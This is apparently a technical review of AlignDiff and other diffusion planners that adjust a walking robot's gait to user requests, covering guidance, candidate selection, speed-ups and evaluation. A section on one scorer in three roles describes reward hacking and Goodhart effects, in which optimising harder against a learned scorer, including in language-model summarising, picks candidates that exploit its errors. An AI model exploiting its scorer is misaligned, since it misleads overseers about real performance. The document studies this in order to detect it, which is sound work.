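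In a demonstration with three typed instructions, the first two raised the walker's speed setting from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.875, and the third asked it to slow down. The rule gives 0.4375 for the last setting, but the published figure lists 0.3875, probably a misprint. "Faster" followed by "slower" does not restore the original setting, since 0.5 goes to 0.75 and then to 0.375.

Each instruction changes only one attribute, so the night-time request takes several instructions. The software also acts on the nearest stored sentence whatever the user says, so even a remark about the weather would change the walk. *Drive As You Like* (2025), which covers self-driving cars, replaces the stored list with a large language model that interprets the request in context and picks a driving strategy for a diffusion planner. This handles more phrasings, but the passenger can still choose only among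 the strategies the developers trained.

### Planning or acting directly

Lu and colleagues found that diffusion planners beat diffusion policies in mazes and in the simulated kitchen, where the robot has to reach a distant goal. On standard running tasks, a diffusion policy beat every planner, so a planner is not the obvious choice for a walking robot. But those tasks only reward running fast, which a policy can do by picking a good action at each moment, whereas most of the walker's attributes describe a stretch of movement.

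AlignDiff matched requests better than three methods that choose actions directly. None of the three was a diffusion policy, so the comparison doesn't show whether the advantage comes from planning or from the more expressive model.

Lu and colleagues also found that plans should usually skip time steps. A plan that records every fourth state covers four times as much time with the same number of states, and this helped in almost all their tests. The walker's plans have 32 consecutive states, about one second of walking. Recording every other state would cover two seconds, but large gaps could miss the moment when the feet are farthest apart, which defines the stride length.

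#### Letting a policy choose how to carry out the plan

Planning and direct action can be combined. An and Zhou (2026), in *DPDP*, join them at the point where a plan becomes an action. Several actions may lead to the next planned state, and an inverse dynamics model favours whichever was most common in the recordings. An and Zhou replace this habit with the preferences of a diffusion policy that has learned which actions bring more reward:

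new probability ∝ P(action | state, planned next state) × P_policy(action | state) / P_recorded(action | state).

Suppose actions A and B are equally likely to reach the planned state, and action C never reaches it. The recordings contain A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, so the inverse dynamics model picks A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. If the policy's own probabilities are 20%, 60% and 20%, the formula changes the probabilities to 25% for A and 75% for B. C stays at zero whatever probability the policy gives it, because it never reaches the planned state.

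An and Zhou built one version that combines the models during sampling and another that trains the result into a single network. Both did better than the planner alone on running and maze tasks. They also beat the policy in the mazes, but the policy did better on the running tasks.

This could be useful for the walker. A team could train the policy on a reward for staying upright, so that the plan sets the style and the policy follows it as steadily as possible. An and Zhou tested only tasks with one fixed reward, so the combination with attribute requests is untested.

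### Guidance strength and the number of candidates

Selection is limited to the plans the model generates, so requests that few plans fit also need guidance. If 5% of the plans fit the request, the chance that at least one of 16 candidates fits is 56%, and with 64 candidates it is 96%. If only 0.1% fit, the chance with 64 candidates is 6%.

The advantage Lu and colleagues found for unguided sampling also depended on the data. Unguided sampling did better in the mazes, where the recordings contain many near-perfect trajectories, but classifier-free guidance did slightly better in the kitchen, where most recordings are poor. The walker's data is more like the kitchen's, because it contains many kinds of gait and any one request suits only a few of the recordings.

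Dong and colleagues don't list the number of candidates in their settings. Each extra candidate adds little time on a graphics card, which can process them in parallel. In *Amortizing Trajectory Diffusion with Keyed Drift Fields*, Puthumanaillam and Ornik (2026) timed Diffuser, the planner of Janner and colleagues, with 20 denoising steps. One candidate took 149 milliseconds, 16 took 172 and 64 took 280. So 64 candidates took less than twice as long as one, although Puthumanaillam and Ornik describe large numbers of candidates as a bottleneck for diffusion planners. Most of the time goes into the denoising steps, which have to run one after another.

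More candidates also give the scorer more chances to make a mistake. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) describes how, in planners that select by expected reward, a plan can score well over its whole length and still begin with a movement the body cannot make. AlignDiff's scorer measures only attributes, so it can also miss such movements, and strong guidance makes impossible plans more likely.

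One remedy is to predict what would happen if the robot tried each candidate. *PlayPolicy* (2026) does this for a robot hand that turns a cube. It samples 1,024 candidates in 61 milliseconds, runs them through a learned physics model in 44, and scores and refines them in another 23 milliseconds. Scoring the predicted movement instead of the planned one would show whether a long-striding plan ended in a fall.

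### Learning the condition from preferences

AlignDiff's users can ask only for attributes its builders named. In *Regularized Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Task Preference Alignment*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2024) let a network learn the condition instead. Their method, CAMP, trains one agent for several tasks, such as opening a door and pressing a button with a robot arm. For each task, a clip with more reward counts as better than one with less, and every clip of that task counts as better than clips of other tasks. A script derived all these preferences from rewards and task names.

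A transformer turns each clip into a code of 16 numbers, with an uncertainty for each. CAMP also learns one "optimal" code per task. Training pulls the codes of better clips towards the optimal code and pushes the others away. Part of the penalty is the triplet loss:

penalty = max(d⁺ − d⁻ + δ, 0),

where d⁺ is the better clip's distance from the optimal code, d⁻ is the worse clip's distance, and δ is a margin. With distances of 1.0 and 1.5 and a margin of 1, the penalty is 0.5. It reaches zero once the worse clip is farther away by at least the margin. Another part of the penalty compares the codes as probability distributions. On its own, that part could push the worse clips away without limit, which made training unstable.

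To carry out a task, the software conditions the diffusion model on the task's optimal code. The model plans a series of states, and an inverse dynamics model supplies the actions.

#### Tying the plan to its condition

A conditional model can partly ignore its condition. When Yu and colleagues conditioned the Decision Diffuser on higher and higher returns in the hopper task, the returns of its plans did not rise smoothly. AlignDiff addresses this problem at run time, through guidance and selection. CAMP addresses it during training by raising the mutual information between plan and code, which measures how much one reveals about the other. A small extra network is trained to infer the code from the diffusion model's noise prediction, and the diffusion model is trained to make the code easier to infer.

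Measuring this on finished plans would require all 200 denoising steps in every round of training, so Yu and colleagues use the noisy plans instead. Adding noise to a plan cannot increase the information it contains about the code, so the mutual information for noisy plans is a lower bound on the quantity they want to raise.

The derivation has a weak step, because it treats a noisy plan and its code as unrelated. Taken literally, the resulting penalty is smallest when the extra network gives the same output for every plan, which would not tie plans to their codes. The accompanying explanation instead describes a network that recovers each plan's own code, and a team rebuilding the method should train the network to do that.

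The extra term raised the score from 80 to 105 on a walking dataset and from 94 to 109 on a hopping dataset, both of which mix expert and mediocre recordings. On the other four benchmarks, the gain was four points or less. Yu and colleagues conclude that the term matters most when the data contain clearly different kinds of behaviour. The recordings for AlignDiff's walker come from 32 different policies, so a similar term might help there too.

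#### What a learned code can and cannot do

Codes of a single number were too simple to guide the arm, and codes of 64 numbers were harder to learn than codes of 16. Yu and colleagues could also add tasks without retraining the diffusion model. They learned new codes for five unseen tasks and reached an average success rate of 36%, compared with 20% for the best alternative. Success rates across the five tasks ranged from 2% to 77%.

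CAMP can't adjust its behaviour to suit the woman with the walker, because each task has one optimal code, which represents the best way of doing it. A slow walk with short steps would have to be a separate task with its own preference pairs.

### Making the planner fast enough

AlignDiff's walker is a simulation that waits for the planner, but a real robot would keep moving, or fall. Dong and colleagues measured how long the planner needs for one action:

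| Denoising steps | Seconds per action | Score for matching requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.286 | 0.628 |
| 5 | 0.145 | 0.621 |
| 3 | 0.089 | 0.587 |

The paper describes these as tests on the walker, but the ten-step score is identical to the hopper's in the main results, so it is unclear which robot the tests used. Five denoising steps take half as long as ten and score almost as well, but they are still too slow for real-time control. In the clips the workers watched, 100 time steps lasted about three seconds, so a robot moving at that rate needs an action every 0.03 seconds. Even with three denoising steps, the planner takes almost three times as long.

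Changing the solver is the easiest thing to try, since it needs no retraining. In Yu and colleagues' tests, a different solver cut the time per denoising step from 15.2 to 1.8 milliseconds but made the plans worse. They attribute the worse plans to continuous movements being harder to generate than images.

#### Reusing the previous plan

Consecutive plans are usually similar, so a planner doesn't have to start from pure noise each time. *Real-Time Iteration Scheme for Diffusion Policy* (2025) reduces the number of denoising steps by starting from an informed guess, and it works with existing policies as they are. *Efficient Diffusion Planning with Temporal Diffusion* (2025) also uses fewer denoising steps per decision. It makes decisions 11 times as often as Diffuser and performs better, and it makes them about 25 times as often as the Decision Diffuser with about the same performance.

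*Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (2025) adds a way for legged robots to plan while moving. Each plan has 11 actions. After the eighth, the software starts computing a new plan while the robot carries out the remaining three. The software skips the first three actions of the new plan because their time has passed. It computes each new plan by starting from the old one, shifted forward in time.

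These methods have drawbacks for an adjustable agent that don't appear in tests with a fixed goal. A request that arrives just after planning has started can take up to 11 time steps to affect the movement, though that is only about a third of a second at the walker's rate. The old plan is also a poor starting point for a new request, because a few denoising steps may not turn a plan for fast walking into one for slow walking. The software should probably start from pure noise whenever the user changes a strength or the mask.

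#### Planning in a single step

Puthumanaillam and Ornik's planner, KDP, turns noise into a complete plan in one pass, without repeated denoising. Training pulls each generated plan towards recordings that begin in similar states, which keeps the plans realistic, and pushes it away from other generated plans that begin in similar states, which keeps them varied.

Results depend heavily on which recordings count as similar. When Puthumanaillam and Ornik compared whole trajectories instead of starting states, the average score on walking and running tasks fell from 91 to 3 because the many unconstrained future states dominated the comparison. The planner drifted towards an average of all the recordings and hardly moved.

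With 64 candidates, KDP takes 4.8 milliseconds per decision, compared with 280 for Diffuser on the same graphics card. It also scored higher on the walking and running tasks, 91 against 83. On a small real drone, KDP planned 38 times a second and reached its goal in 94% of flights, while Diffuser planned four times a second and reached it in 92%.

To follow a user's request, KDP would have to compare strengths and masks as well as starting states. Few recordings would match an unusual request on all three, so the pull would be estimated from little data. KDP also has no guidance step, so matching the request would depend more on selection by the attribute strength model. Each plan takes so little compute that the software could generate hundreds of candidates.

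Another way to speed up decisions is to use the slow planner only during training. *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* turns a trained diffusion planner into a small model that makes more than 800 decisions a second on a laptop processor, with similar or better results on standard benchmarks. An AlignDiff version would have to take the strengths and the mask as inputs and be trained on the whole range of requests, including rare ones such as a slow, low gait with short strides.

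## Measuring whether the agent does what was asked

In 2023, Dong and colleagues tested how closely robots controlled by AlignDiff followed a request, how quickly they switched to a new one, whether they could move in ways missing from the recordings, and how much bad data they could tolerate. These tests measure preference satisfaction, or how well the behaviour met the stated preference. They hardly measure task success, because the robots' only task is to move to the right.

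### The agents that AlignDiff competed against

The team compared AlignDiff with three agents that take the same strengths and mask as input but output actions directly:

- **Conditional imitation** is a small network that learns to copy the recorded action, given the state and the strengths of the clip it came from. It follows a recipe from 2022.
- **The sequence model** is a transformer adapted from the Decision Transformer of 2021. It takes the request as its first input, then the states and actions so far, and predicts the next action.
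- **Value learning** uses an offline reinforcement learning algorithm from 2021, which needs a reward. The team trained one for single time steps as Guan and colleagues had done, with the attribute strength model deciding which of two clips was closer to a request.

All four agents learned from the same attribute strength model to make the comparison fair, but only AlignDiff also uses this model while it runs, to choose among candidate plans. The value-learning agent is also at a disadvantage because a sum of single-step rewards can't represent an attribute such as stride length. Some of AlignDiff's lead may therefore come from these differences and not from the diffusion model. Running AlignDiff with a single candidate plan would have shown how much the selection step contributes.

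### Matching a request

Each trial in the main test starts the robot in a random state with a random list of target strengths and a random mask. The agent runs for a fixed number of steps, and the attribute strength model estimates the attribute strengths in the resulting behaviour. The error is the average absolute difference between the requested and estimated strengths. If the request is 0.2 for both speed and stride length and the estimates are 0.25 and 0.35, the error is 0.10.

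Dong and colleagues summarise many trials with a curve that shows, for each error threshold, the share of trials with an error below it. The agent's score is the area under this curve, and a higher score is better.

The thresholds are on a logarithmic scale, so halving a trial's error adds the same amount to the area wherever the error falls within their range. If the thresholds run from 0.01 to 1, a trial with an error of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the average, one with an error of 0.05 adds 0.65, and one with an error of 0.025 adds 0.80. Reducing the error from 0.04 to 0.02, which few people would notice, therefore adds the same 0.15 as reducing it from 0.4 to 0.2, which most would.

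| Robot and labels | Conditional imitation | Sequence model | Value learning | AlignDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, human labels | 0.305 | 0.387 | 0.300 | 0.485 |
| Walker, human labels | 0.322 | 0.341 | 0.435 | 0.597 |
| Humanoid, human labels | 0.262 | 0.272 | 0.262 | 0.313 |
| Average, human labels | 0.296 | 0.333 | 0.332 | 0.465 |
| Average, scripted labels | 0.285 | 0.388 | 0.370 | 0.525 |

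AlignDiff had the largest area for every robot and both kinds of label. Its lead on the walker was far larger than the variation between training runs, about 0.02. On the assumed scale, the average lead of 0.13 with human labels would mean that AlignDiff's typical error was a little more than half the best baseline's.

For the humanoid, the area hardly distinguishes a robot that walks from one that doesn't. AlignDiff's 0.313 is only 0.041 above the sequence model, whose own result varied by 0.029. Yet Dong and colleagues write that the baselines failed to learn useful policies for this robot, and in the videos on their project page a baseline humanoid can't walk.

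Such low numbers would be easier to interpret alongside a simple control, an agent that ignores the request and always shows a strength of 0.5. If the targets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this agent's area on the assumed scale is about 0.36 when the mask leaves one attribute on and about 0.31 when it leaves on all three of the humanoid's. The exact figures depend on the range of thresholds, but the assumed range fits what Dong and colleagues report for the hopper. About 10% of its trials had an error below 0.02 and about 90% below 0.1, which would give an area of roughly two thirds, close to the reported 0.628. An area near 0.3 may therefore reflect no response to the request.

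The team also rebuilt the method of Guan and colleagues, whose published code avoids new training by searching the policies that produced the dataset. At every step, the rebuilt version generated an action from each of the walker's 32 recorded policies and took the action with the highest reward. It scored 0.293 with scripted labels, against 0.445 for value learning and 0.621 for AlignDiff. Each of the 32 policies had learned a single way of moving and behaved erratically outside it, and the trials began in random states. The test puts the method at a disadvantage because Guan and colleagues designed it for customising one skill at a time.

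### Asking people to sort the clips

People also judged the results. The team set one attribute to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, recorded five seconds of movement at each setting and shuffled the three clips. An evaluator then assigned the levels 0, 1 and 2 to the clips, using each level once. She could mark any clip she couldn't place as "None". In the walker's questionnaire, she first saw three seconds of earlier movement, along with the attribute's strength, as a reference.

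424 people filled in 2,160 questionnaires, or 270 sets of clips for each of the four methods under each kind of label. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Three of the published baseline averages don't match the rows above them, so the averages here are recalculated from the rows.

| Robot and labels | Conditional imitation | Sequence model | Value learning | AlignDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
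| Hopper, human labels | 0.0 | 32.8 | 15.6 | 95.2 |
| Walker, human labels | 4.8 | 2.6 | 59.0 | 93.8 |
| Humanoid, human labels | 21.8 | 27.7 | 0.0 | 66.1 |
| Average, human labels | 8.9 | 21.0 | 24.9 | 85.0 |
| Average, scripted labels | 8.8 | 36.8 | 29.9 | 73.9 |

These results are the best evidence that AlignDiff does what its users ask, because the attribute strength model plays no part in the scoring. The averages hide one close result, on the hopper with scripted labels, where AlignDiff reached 85.5% and the sequence model 80.9%.

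#### What a score of 25% means

Three clips can be put in six orders, so an evaluator who guesses gets the whole order right 16.7% of the time. If the percentages count single clips instead of whole orders, guessing gives 33.3%. Dong and colleagues don't say which they counted, but several baselines score far below both figures, probably because evaluators could answer "None".

Suppose a share q of the evaluators see no difference and answer "None", and the others guess. The score is then (1 − q) / 6. Conditional imitation's 4.8% on the walker would correspond to q = 0.71. A score of zero may mean that everyone answered "None", or that everyone who gave another answer was wrong.

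The baselines' percentages therefore mix two kinds of failure, clips that look alike and clips in the wrong order. A score of 25% could mean that most viewers were undecided and the rest ordered the clips correctly, or that viewers ordered them slightly better than chance. Publishing the share of "None" answers would separate these cases. AlignDiff's score is much less affected by this ambiguity. Even if everyone who couldn't tell had guessed, a score of 85% for getting the whole order right would mean that 82% of the evaluators could tell the levels apart.

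Dong and colleagues also tested whether men and women, or people with and without experience of AI, sorted the clips with different accuracy. They found no significant difference (p = 0.82 and 0.89) and concluded that the questionnaire was unbiased. That conclusion is too strong, because a confusing question or a misleading camera angle would affect all of these groups alike.

The three levels are also far apart. An agent that answered requests for 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 with strengths of 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65 could still get a perfect score because the order would be right. Evaluators can also correctly sort behaviour that nobody would want. At a human likeness of 0.5, the humanoid could only move on one leg, and at 0.1 it collapsed, yet evaluators sorted this attribute correctly 73% of the time.

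### Changing the request while the robot moves

For the switching test, the team ran the walker for 800 steps and changed its targets every 200 steps, about six seconds at the frame rate of the workers' clips. The speed targets came from the three typed instructions described earlier, and the torso-height targets were 0.8, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.35. The team read the actual speed and height from the simulator. AlignDiff followed the targets quickly and accurately, while the baselines changed speed and height in the right direction but missed the targets. On the project page, a baseline walker eventually reaches different torso heights, but it takes much longer.

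This test measures physical quantities, so it doesn't rely on the attribute strength model to grade the walk. The model still affects the test, because the team used the recordings it had labelled to find which speed a strength of 0.75 stands for. Dong and colleagues show curves from a single starting state. They don't report how long the walker takes to settle at a new target or how often it falls during a change, and both matter to someone who turns the speed down while the machine is walking.

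Dong and colleagues also placed the walker in two tasks from another benchmark, crossing gaps and avoiding obstacles, although its training recordings contained only ordinary locomotion. A person adjusted its speed, torso height and stride length as it walked, and it completed both tasks. This shows that the controls are responsive enough for a person to steer the walker, but not that the agent can handle obstacles itself, because the person decided when to duck and when to lengthen the stride. They report no success rate or number of attempts.

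### Gaps and noise in the recordings

The covering test checks whether the agent can produce the full range of recorded behaviour, and perhaps more. Dong and colleagues drew target strengths evenly between 0 and 1, ran the agent, and measured the resulting speed or torso height. They divided the plane of targets and results into small cells and plotted how many runs fell into each. The same plot for the recordings has empty regions because the recordings come from only 32 policies. AlignDiff's plot covers the recorded regions and fills in some of the empty ones, which they take as a sign of new behaviour.

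A run in an empty cell pairs a target strength with a speed that no recording of that strength showed. This is reasonable when the cell fills a gap between two recorded speeds, since a user would expect an intermediate speed there. The run is a good result if its cell lies on the line joining the recorded neighbours, and an error if the cell is far from that line.

The team also asked whether AlignDiff can combine attributes in ways that don't appear in the recordings. The plots can't show whether it does, because each one shows a single attribute against its own measurement. A walker could reach every speed and every torso height and still be unable to walk slowly with its torso low.

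To test how well the agents tolerate bad data, the team retrained all four on walker recordings in which random movements made up 20% or 50% of the total.

| Random data | Conditional imitation | Sequence model | Value learning | AlignDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.319 | 0.338 | 0.455 | 0.634 |
| 20% | 0.320 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.559 |
| 50% | 0.300 | 0.281 | 0.305 | 0.384 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that AlignDiff is the most robust method. It kept the largest area at every noise level, and with 20% random data it lost 12% of its score while value learning lost 29%. But with 50% random data, AlignDiff lost 39% of its score and most of its lead over the baselines. Conditional imitation lost only 6%, though its score was low to begin with.

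The area may understate the damage. A robot that lies on the floor covers no distance and keeps its torso low, so it perfectly satisfies a request for a speed of 0 and a torso height of 0. Random movements probably add many such clips, all with low strengths for speed. A planner that learns from them could produce a fall when asked for slow walking, and the error curve would count that as a success.

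### One scorer in three roles

The attribute strength model labels the recordings, picks the plan, and scores the matching test. If it overestimates the speed of long strides, the same error affects all three steps, so the test doesn't reveal it.

Choosing the plan that scores closest to the request makes this worse. Suppose the user asks for a speed of 0.2, but the true speeds of the generated plans are normally distributed around 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose the scorer's errors are also normally distributed, around zero, with the same standard deviation. With enough candidates, one will score almost exactly 0.2. Its true speed will be about 0.3 on average, because half of the gap between 0.4 and 0.2 is a real difference in speed and half is scorer error. If the walker follows this plan and the same scorer repeats its error on the walk, the grade will be nearly perfect even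 though the walker misses the request by about 0.1. Generating more candidates improves the grade but does not reduce the real error.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) produced it deliberately in a text-summarising task by corrupting a scorer's highest scores. The more candidates the software chose from, the more often it picked one with a corrupted score.

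#### How far a planner can drift from its scorer

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measured the effect in robot control. Its planner samples 256 short action sequences around the plan of an agent that imitates recordings. A scorer fitted to preference labels rates the sequences, and the planner carries out the first action of their weighted average. Lowering a temperature setting makes the weights favour high scores more strongly, so the planner optimises harder for the score.

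In one experiment, an author compared 300 pairs of clips of a robot arm at a drawer. Excluding pairs the author couldn't decide, 97.6% of the labels agreed with the true ranking. With the gentlest search, the arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs. With harder search, at every temperature of 0.1 or below, it failed in all 20, although the imitating agent on its own opened the drawer in all 10 runs. Across the tasks, harder search cut the true return by up to 76%, while the scorers' accuracy on unseen label pairs stayed between 75% and 97%.

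On a simulated running robot, searching harder lowered the true return from 480 to 262 when the scorer was fitted to crowd workers' labels, but raised it from 884 to 980 when the scorer was perfect. The drop therefore came from the scorer, not the search.

Bakshi and Bose also proved that if the planner picks the highest-scoring of N candidates, its real gain over an average candidate can differ from the apparent gain by at most σ√(N − 1), where σ is the spread of the scorer's errors across the candidates. For 256 candidates, that is about 16σ. An error that is the same for every candidate does no harm, because it doesn't change which one the planner picks. A scorer's accuracy on recorded pairs is weak evidence about σ, because the planner's candidates can differ from the recordings in ways that the recordings don't differ from one another.

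A failure as complete as the drawer's is less likely for AlignDiff's walker, because AlignDiff uses a moderate strength and its plans resemble the recordings. But the matching test could not have detected a smaller failure.

#### Scoring the same choice twice

The remedy is to score each chosen plan again with a more accurate judge. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, did this for a pretrained robot policy on 60 simulated cases, ten times each. They predicted what each candidate action would do using a simulator with deliberately added errors, then scored the winning action again in the accurate simulator.

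When the robot had to place a frying pan, raising the number of candidates from 5 to 75 increased the winner's predicted score from 0.119 to 0.196, while its accurate score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. Khattar and colleagues picked this task because it shows the problem clearly, and the average over all cases is milder. Going from 1 to 75 candidates raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% with the faulty simulators, and to 49.8% with the accurate one. Safety violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the faulty simulators, and to 4.5% with the accurate one. So selection with an imperfect scorer usually still helps, but by less than its scores suggest.

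AlignDiff's results hint that the scorer's grades can differ from people's judgement. By the area under the error curve, AlignDiff did better with scripted labels than with human labels (0.525 against 0.465), and Dong and colleagues suggest that this is because scripts make no mistakes. But people sorted the clips better when the agent had learned from human labels. The two areas aren't strictly comparable, because a different scorer produced each.

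### What the evaluators were not asked

In these tests, the software set the levels and the evaluators put the clips in order. Nobody asked the walker for something they wanted themselves. An evaluator could sort three clips correctly and dislike all of them, or find the walk at 0.1 still too fast for a house where people are sleeping.

The feedback loop of Guan and colleagues is closer to real use because it ends when the user accepts a clip, which measures satisfaction directly. But their walker experiments used a script in place of the user, so they don't show whether people would have been satisfied either. Even when a user accepts a clip, the request may not have captured what they care about, and that has to be checked separately.

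### Checks that would close the gaps

Tests of adjustable agents have improved since 2023. Petitbois, Portelas and Lamprier (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment*, define each style by a short hand-written program that sorts a stretch of movement into classes such as slow or fast. The score is the percentage of time steps whose class matches the request, averaged over ten runs for each of five training seeds. On a simulated running robot, their agent scored 78% and the best earlier method scored 58%. An agent that never received the request scored 30%, which serves as a baseline. Petitbois and colleagues report task performance separately. When they gave priority to the task reward, returns rose and the match with the requested style fell.

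The same programs label the training data and grade the result, but they compute a fixed measurement, so there are no learned errors for an agent to exploit. Their measurements are coarse because they use a few classes instead of a continuous scale, and nobody can write a program that measures human likeness.

For AlignDiff's walker, the following checks would cover what the 2023 tests left out:

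1. **Grade with a different instrument.** The simulator can measure speed, torso height and the distance between the feet. For human likeness, the team needs people or a second scorer, which should learn from other workers' answers about other clips so that it doesn't inherit the first one's errors.
2. **Score every chosen plan twice and vary the number of candidates.** If the first scorer's error keeps shrinking between 1, 16 and 64 candidates while the independent one stops improving, the extra candidates only exploit mistakes.
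3. **Check the scorer on the planner's own plans.** Bakshi and Bose used 100 ranked pairs of candidates to limit how hard their planner searched. It then kept 86% to 94% of the imitating agent's return on two tasks where hard search had failed. They ranked the pairs by the true return. With real users a person would have to do it, and this can't reveal a bias that the person shares with the scorer.
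4. **Include an agent that can't see the request.** Its score marks the bottom of the scale for each robot and each number of active attributes.
5. **Count falls separately.** Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, report task success apart from preference satisfaction and give no credit for satisfaction when the task fails. The equivalent for the walker is to give no credit for a slow walk that ends on the floor.
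6. **Test fine differences and combinations.** Evaluators could compare 0.4 with 0.5, or judge which of two clips is nearer to a reference clip. Requests that set two or three attributes at once need their own results, as do "None" answers.
7. **Time the changes.** For each new target, the team can report how long the walker takes to come within a set distance of it and how often it stumbles on the way.
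8. **Let people make their own requests.** Each person would set the controls, watch the result and say whether it is what they asked for, and the researchers would record how many adjustments they needed before they accepted it or gave up.

The simulator already provides the measurements needed to grade speed and torso height, count falls and time changes in behaviour, so these checks need no new labels. Testing the agent with people takes the most work, because it needs participants with their own preferences and a planner fast enough that they don't have to wait for each clip.

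## Handling requests that the training data does not cover

The walker learned from recordings of 32 policies, and users will ask for walks that none of those policies produced. In the covering test, AlignDiff filled some gaps between recorded speeds, but a request for top speed with the shortest possible steps is harder to meet. Such a request can fail because it is physically impossible, because it is possible but no recording shows how to do it, or because the recordings that match it do so only by luck.

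These failures look alike to the user, who asked for one walk and got another, but their remedies differ. The software should lower an impossible request to something the body can reach. A gap in the recordings needs new behaviour, and lucky recordings need different labels.

### Asking for the best of everything

*MODULI* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a diffusion planner for users who weight several objectives, such as speed and saving energy. Like the Decision Diffuser, it plans states and uses an inverse dynamics model to infer the actions. The planner is conditioned on the weights and a target return for each objective. In training, both come with the recorded trajectory. At run time the user gives only the weights, so the software has to fill in the targets.

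If a user wants as much as possible of everything, requesting the maximum for every objective can give the model a condition that never occurred in training. For example, the software could scale each objective so that 0 is the lowest return in the dataset and 1 is the highest, then always request 1 for all of them. The fastest recorded trajectory used a lot of energy, and the one that used the least energy was slow, so no recording scores 1 on both.

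MODULI instead measures each trajectory against others with similar weights. In one version, the software gathers the trajectories whose weights lie within a small distance of the trajectory's own (0.001 with two objectives) and scales the returns within that group:

scaled return = (return − lowest in the group) / (highest in the group − lowest in the group).

Suppose both objectives have returns from 0 to 100 across the whole dataset. Among trajectories with about 80% of the weight on speed, the speed returns range from 60 to 90 and the energy returns from 30 to 50. A trajectory with returns of 84 for speed and 46 for energy gets 0.84 and 0.46 on the dataset-wide scale, but 0.8 and 0.8 on the group's scale. On the group's scale, a request for 1 and 1 means 90 for speed and 50 for energy. These maxima may still come from different trajectories, but policies with nearly the same weights tend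 to behave alike, so the mismatch should be small.

The other version trains a small network to predict the best returns for any set of weights, using only trajectories that no other trajectory dominates. It then divides each trajectory's returns by the prediction.

The table compares the scalings by hypervolume, where higher is better. The expert recordings come from policies that are each close to the best for their weights. The amateur recordings come from the same policies, but with random disturbances 65% of the time.

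| Recordings | Scaled over the whole dataset | Scaled by predicted best | Scaled within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, amateur | 1.58 | 1.94 | 1.98 |
| Walker, amateur | 4.02 | 4.94 | 5.03 |
| Hopper, expert | 1.48 | 2.07 | 2.07 |
| Walker, expert | 2.70 | 5.18 | 5.20 |

Requesting the dataset-wide maximum reduced the expert walker's hypervolume by almost half. Yuan and colleagues think this request gave the planner nearly the same inaccurate guidance for every user, so different weights led to similar, poor behaviour. The prediction network did slightly worse than group scaling on amateur data, where few trajectories are good enough to learn from.

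Across 12 datasets that cover the full range of weights, MODULI had the largest hypervolume on ten, tied on one and fell just short on the other. On the six amateur datasets, it also beat the policies that produced the recordings.

AlignDiff's attribute strengths have the same weakness as the dataset-wide scale, because each attribute ranges from 0 to 1 regardless of the others. A team could apply the group scaling to the controls. Once a user sets the speed to 0.9, the software would find recorded pieces with a speed near 0.9 and offer only the stride lengths that occur among them. This would block most impossible requests, but also some possible ones, because the recordings show only what 32 policies did, which may not cover everything the body can do.

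### Targets that the recordings reached by luck

In MODULI, the best return in a group sets the target for every user with similar weights. If the best trajectory was lucky, the target is too high, and the planner learns the wrong way to reach it.

Suppose the walker can choose between two actions, and the recordings contain each of them equally often. Action A reaches a speed of 0.9 one time in ten, when the foot happens to grip well, and 0.1 otherwise. Action B always reaches 0.7. Every recording that reached 0.9 began with A, so an agent that imitates recordings with the requested speed always chooses A when the user asks for 0.9. Its average speed is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. More recordings don't help, because those that reach 0.9 will still all begin with A.

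*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a small gambling game to show that a model asked for a given reward can copy actions that earned it only by luck. One action always pays 1, and two others pay a random amount and lose money on average. A model asked for a reward of 1 should take the safe action, but a third of the recordings with a reward of exactly 1 are of winning gambles. The model therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average reward is −0.17.

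#### When a lower target helps

In the walker example, the user can avoid the problem by asking for 0.7, which selects B. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives a case in which no target works. Suppose a good action succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, but only 10 of 100 recorded attempts use the good action and the other 90 use the bad one. Each action then accounts for nine successes, so an agent that imitates the successes picks each action half the time. It succeeds in 50% of its attempts, although always picking the good action would succeed in 90%.

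They also proved a limit on the damage. If the target falls by the reward received at each step, the average return falls short of the requested one by at most

ε (1/α + 2) H²,

where ε is the chance that a step turns out differently from usual, α is the share of recordings that reach the target, and H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. With ten steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 2.2 out of a possible 10. If only 1% of the recordings reach the target, the limit is 10.2, which guarantees nothing. Rare requests are therefore the ones most exposed to luck.

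If the environment has no chance events, ε is zero, and with unlimited data the agent reaches its target, provided that some whole trajectory in the data reached it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that these methods can't in general join the good first half of one trajectory to the good second half of another. Algorithms that estimate future reward can do this.

#### Labels without the luck

Paster and colleagues proved that an agent trained by imitation can reliably reach a target only if the target is independent of how chance events turned out. Their method, ESPER, replaces each trajectory's return with one that meets this condition. It sorts the trajectories into clusters using two competing networks. The first assigns the clusters and is trained to make them help predict the agent's actions. The second predicts the next state, and the first is penalised whenever knowing the cluster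 makes that prediction easier. The clusters therefore come to reflect the agent's behaviour rather than chance. ESPER then labels each trajectory with the average return of its cluster.

In the walker example, all recordings of A would get the label 0.18 and all recordings of B the label 0.7. The fastest walk the user could request would then be 0.7, and she would get it.

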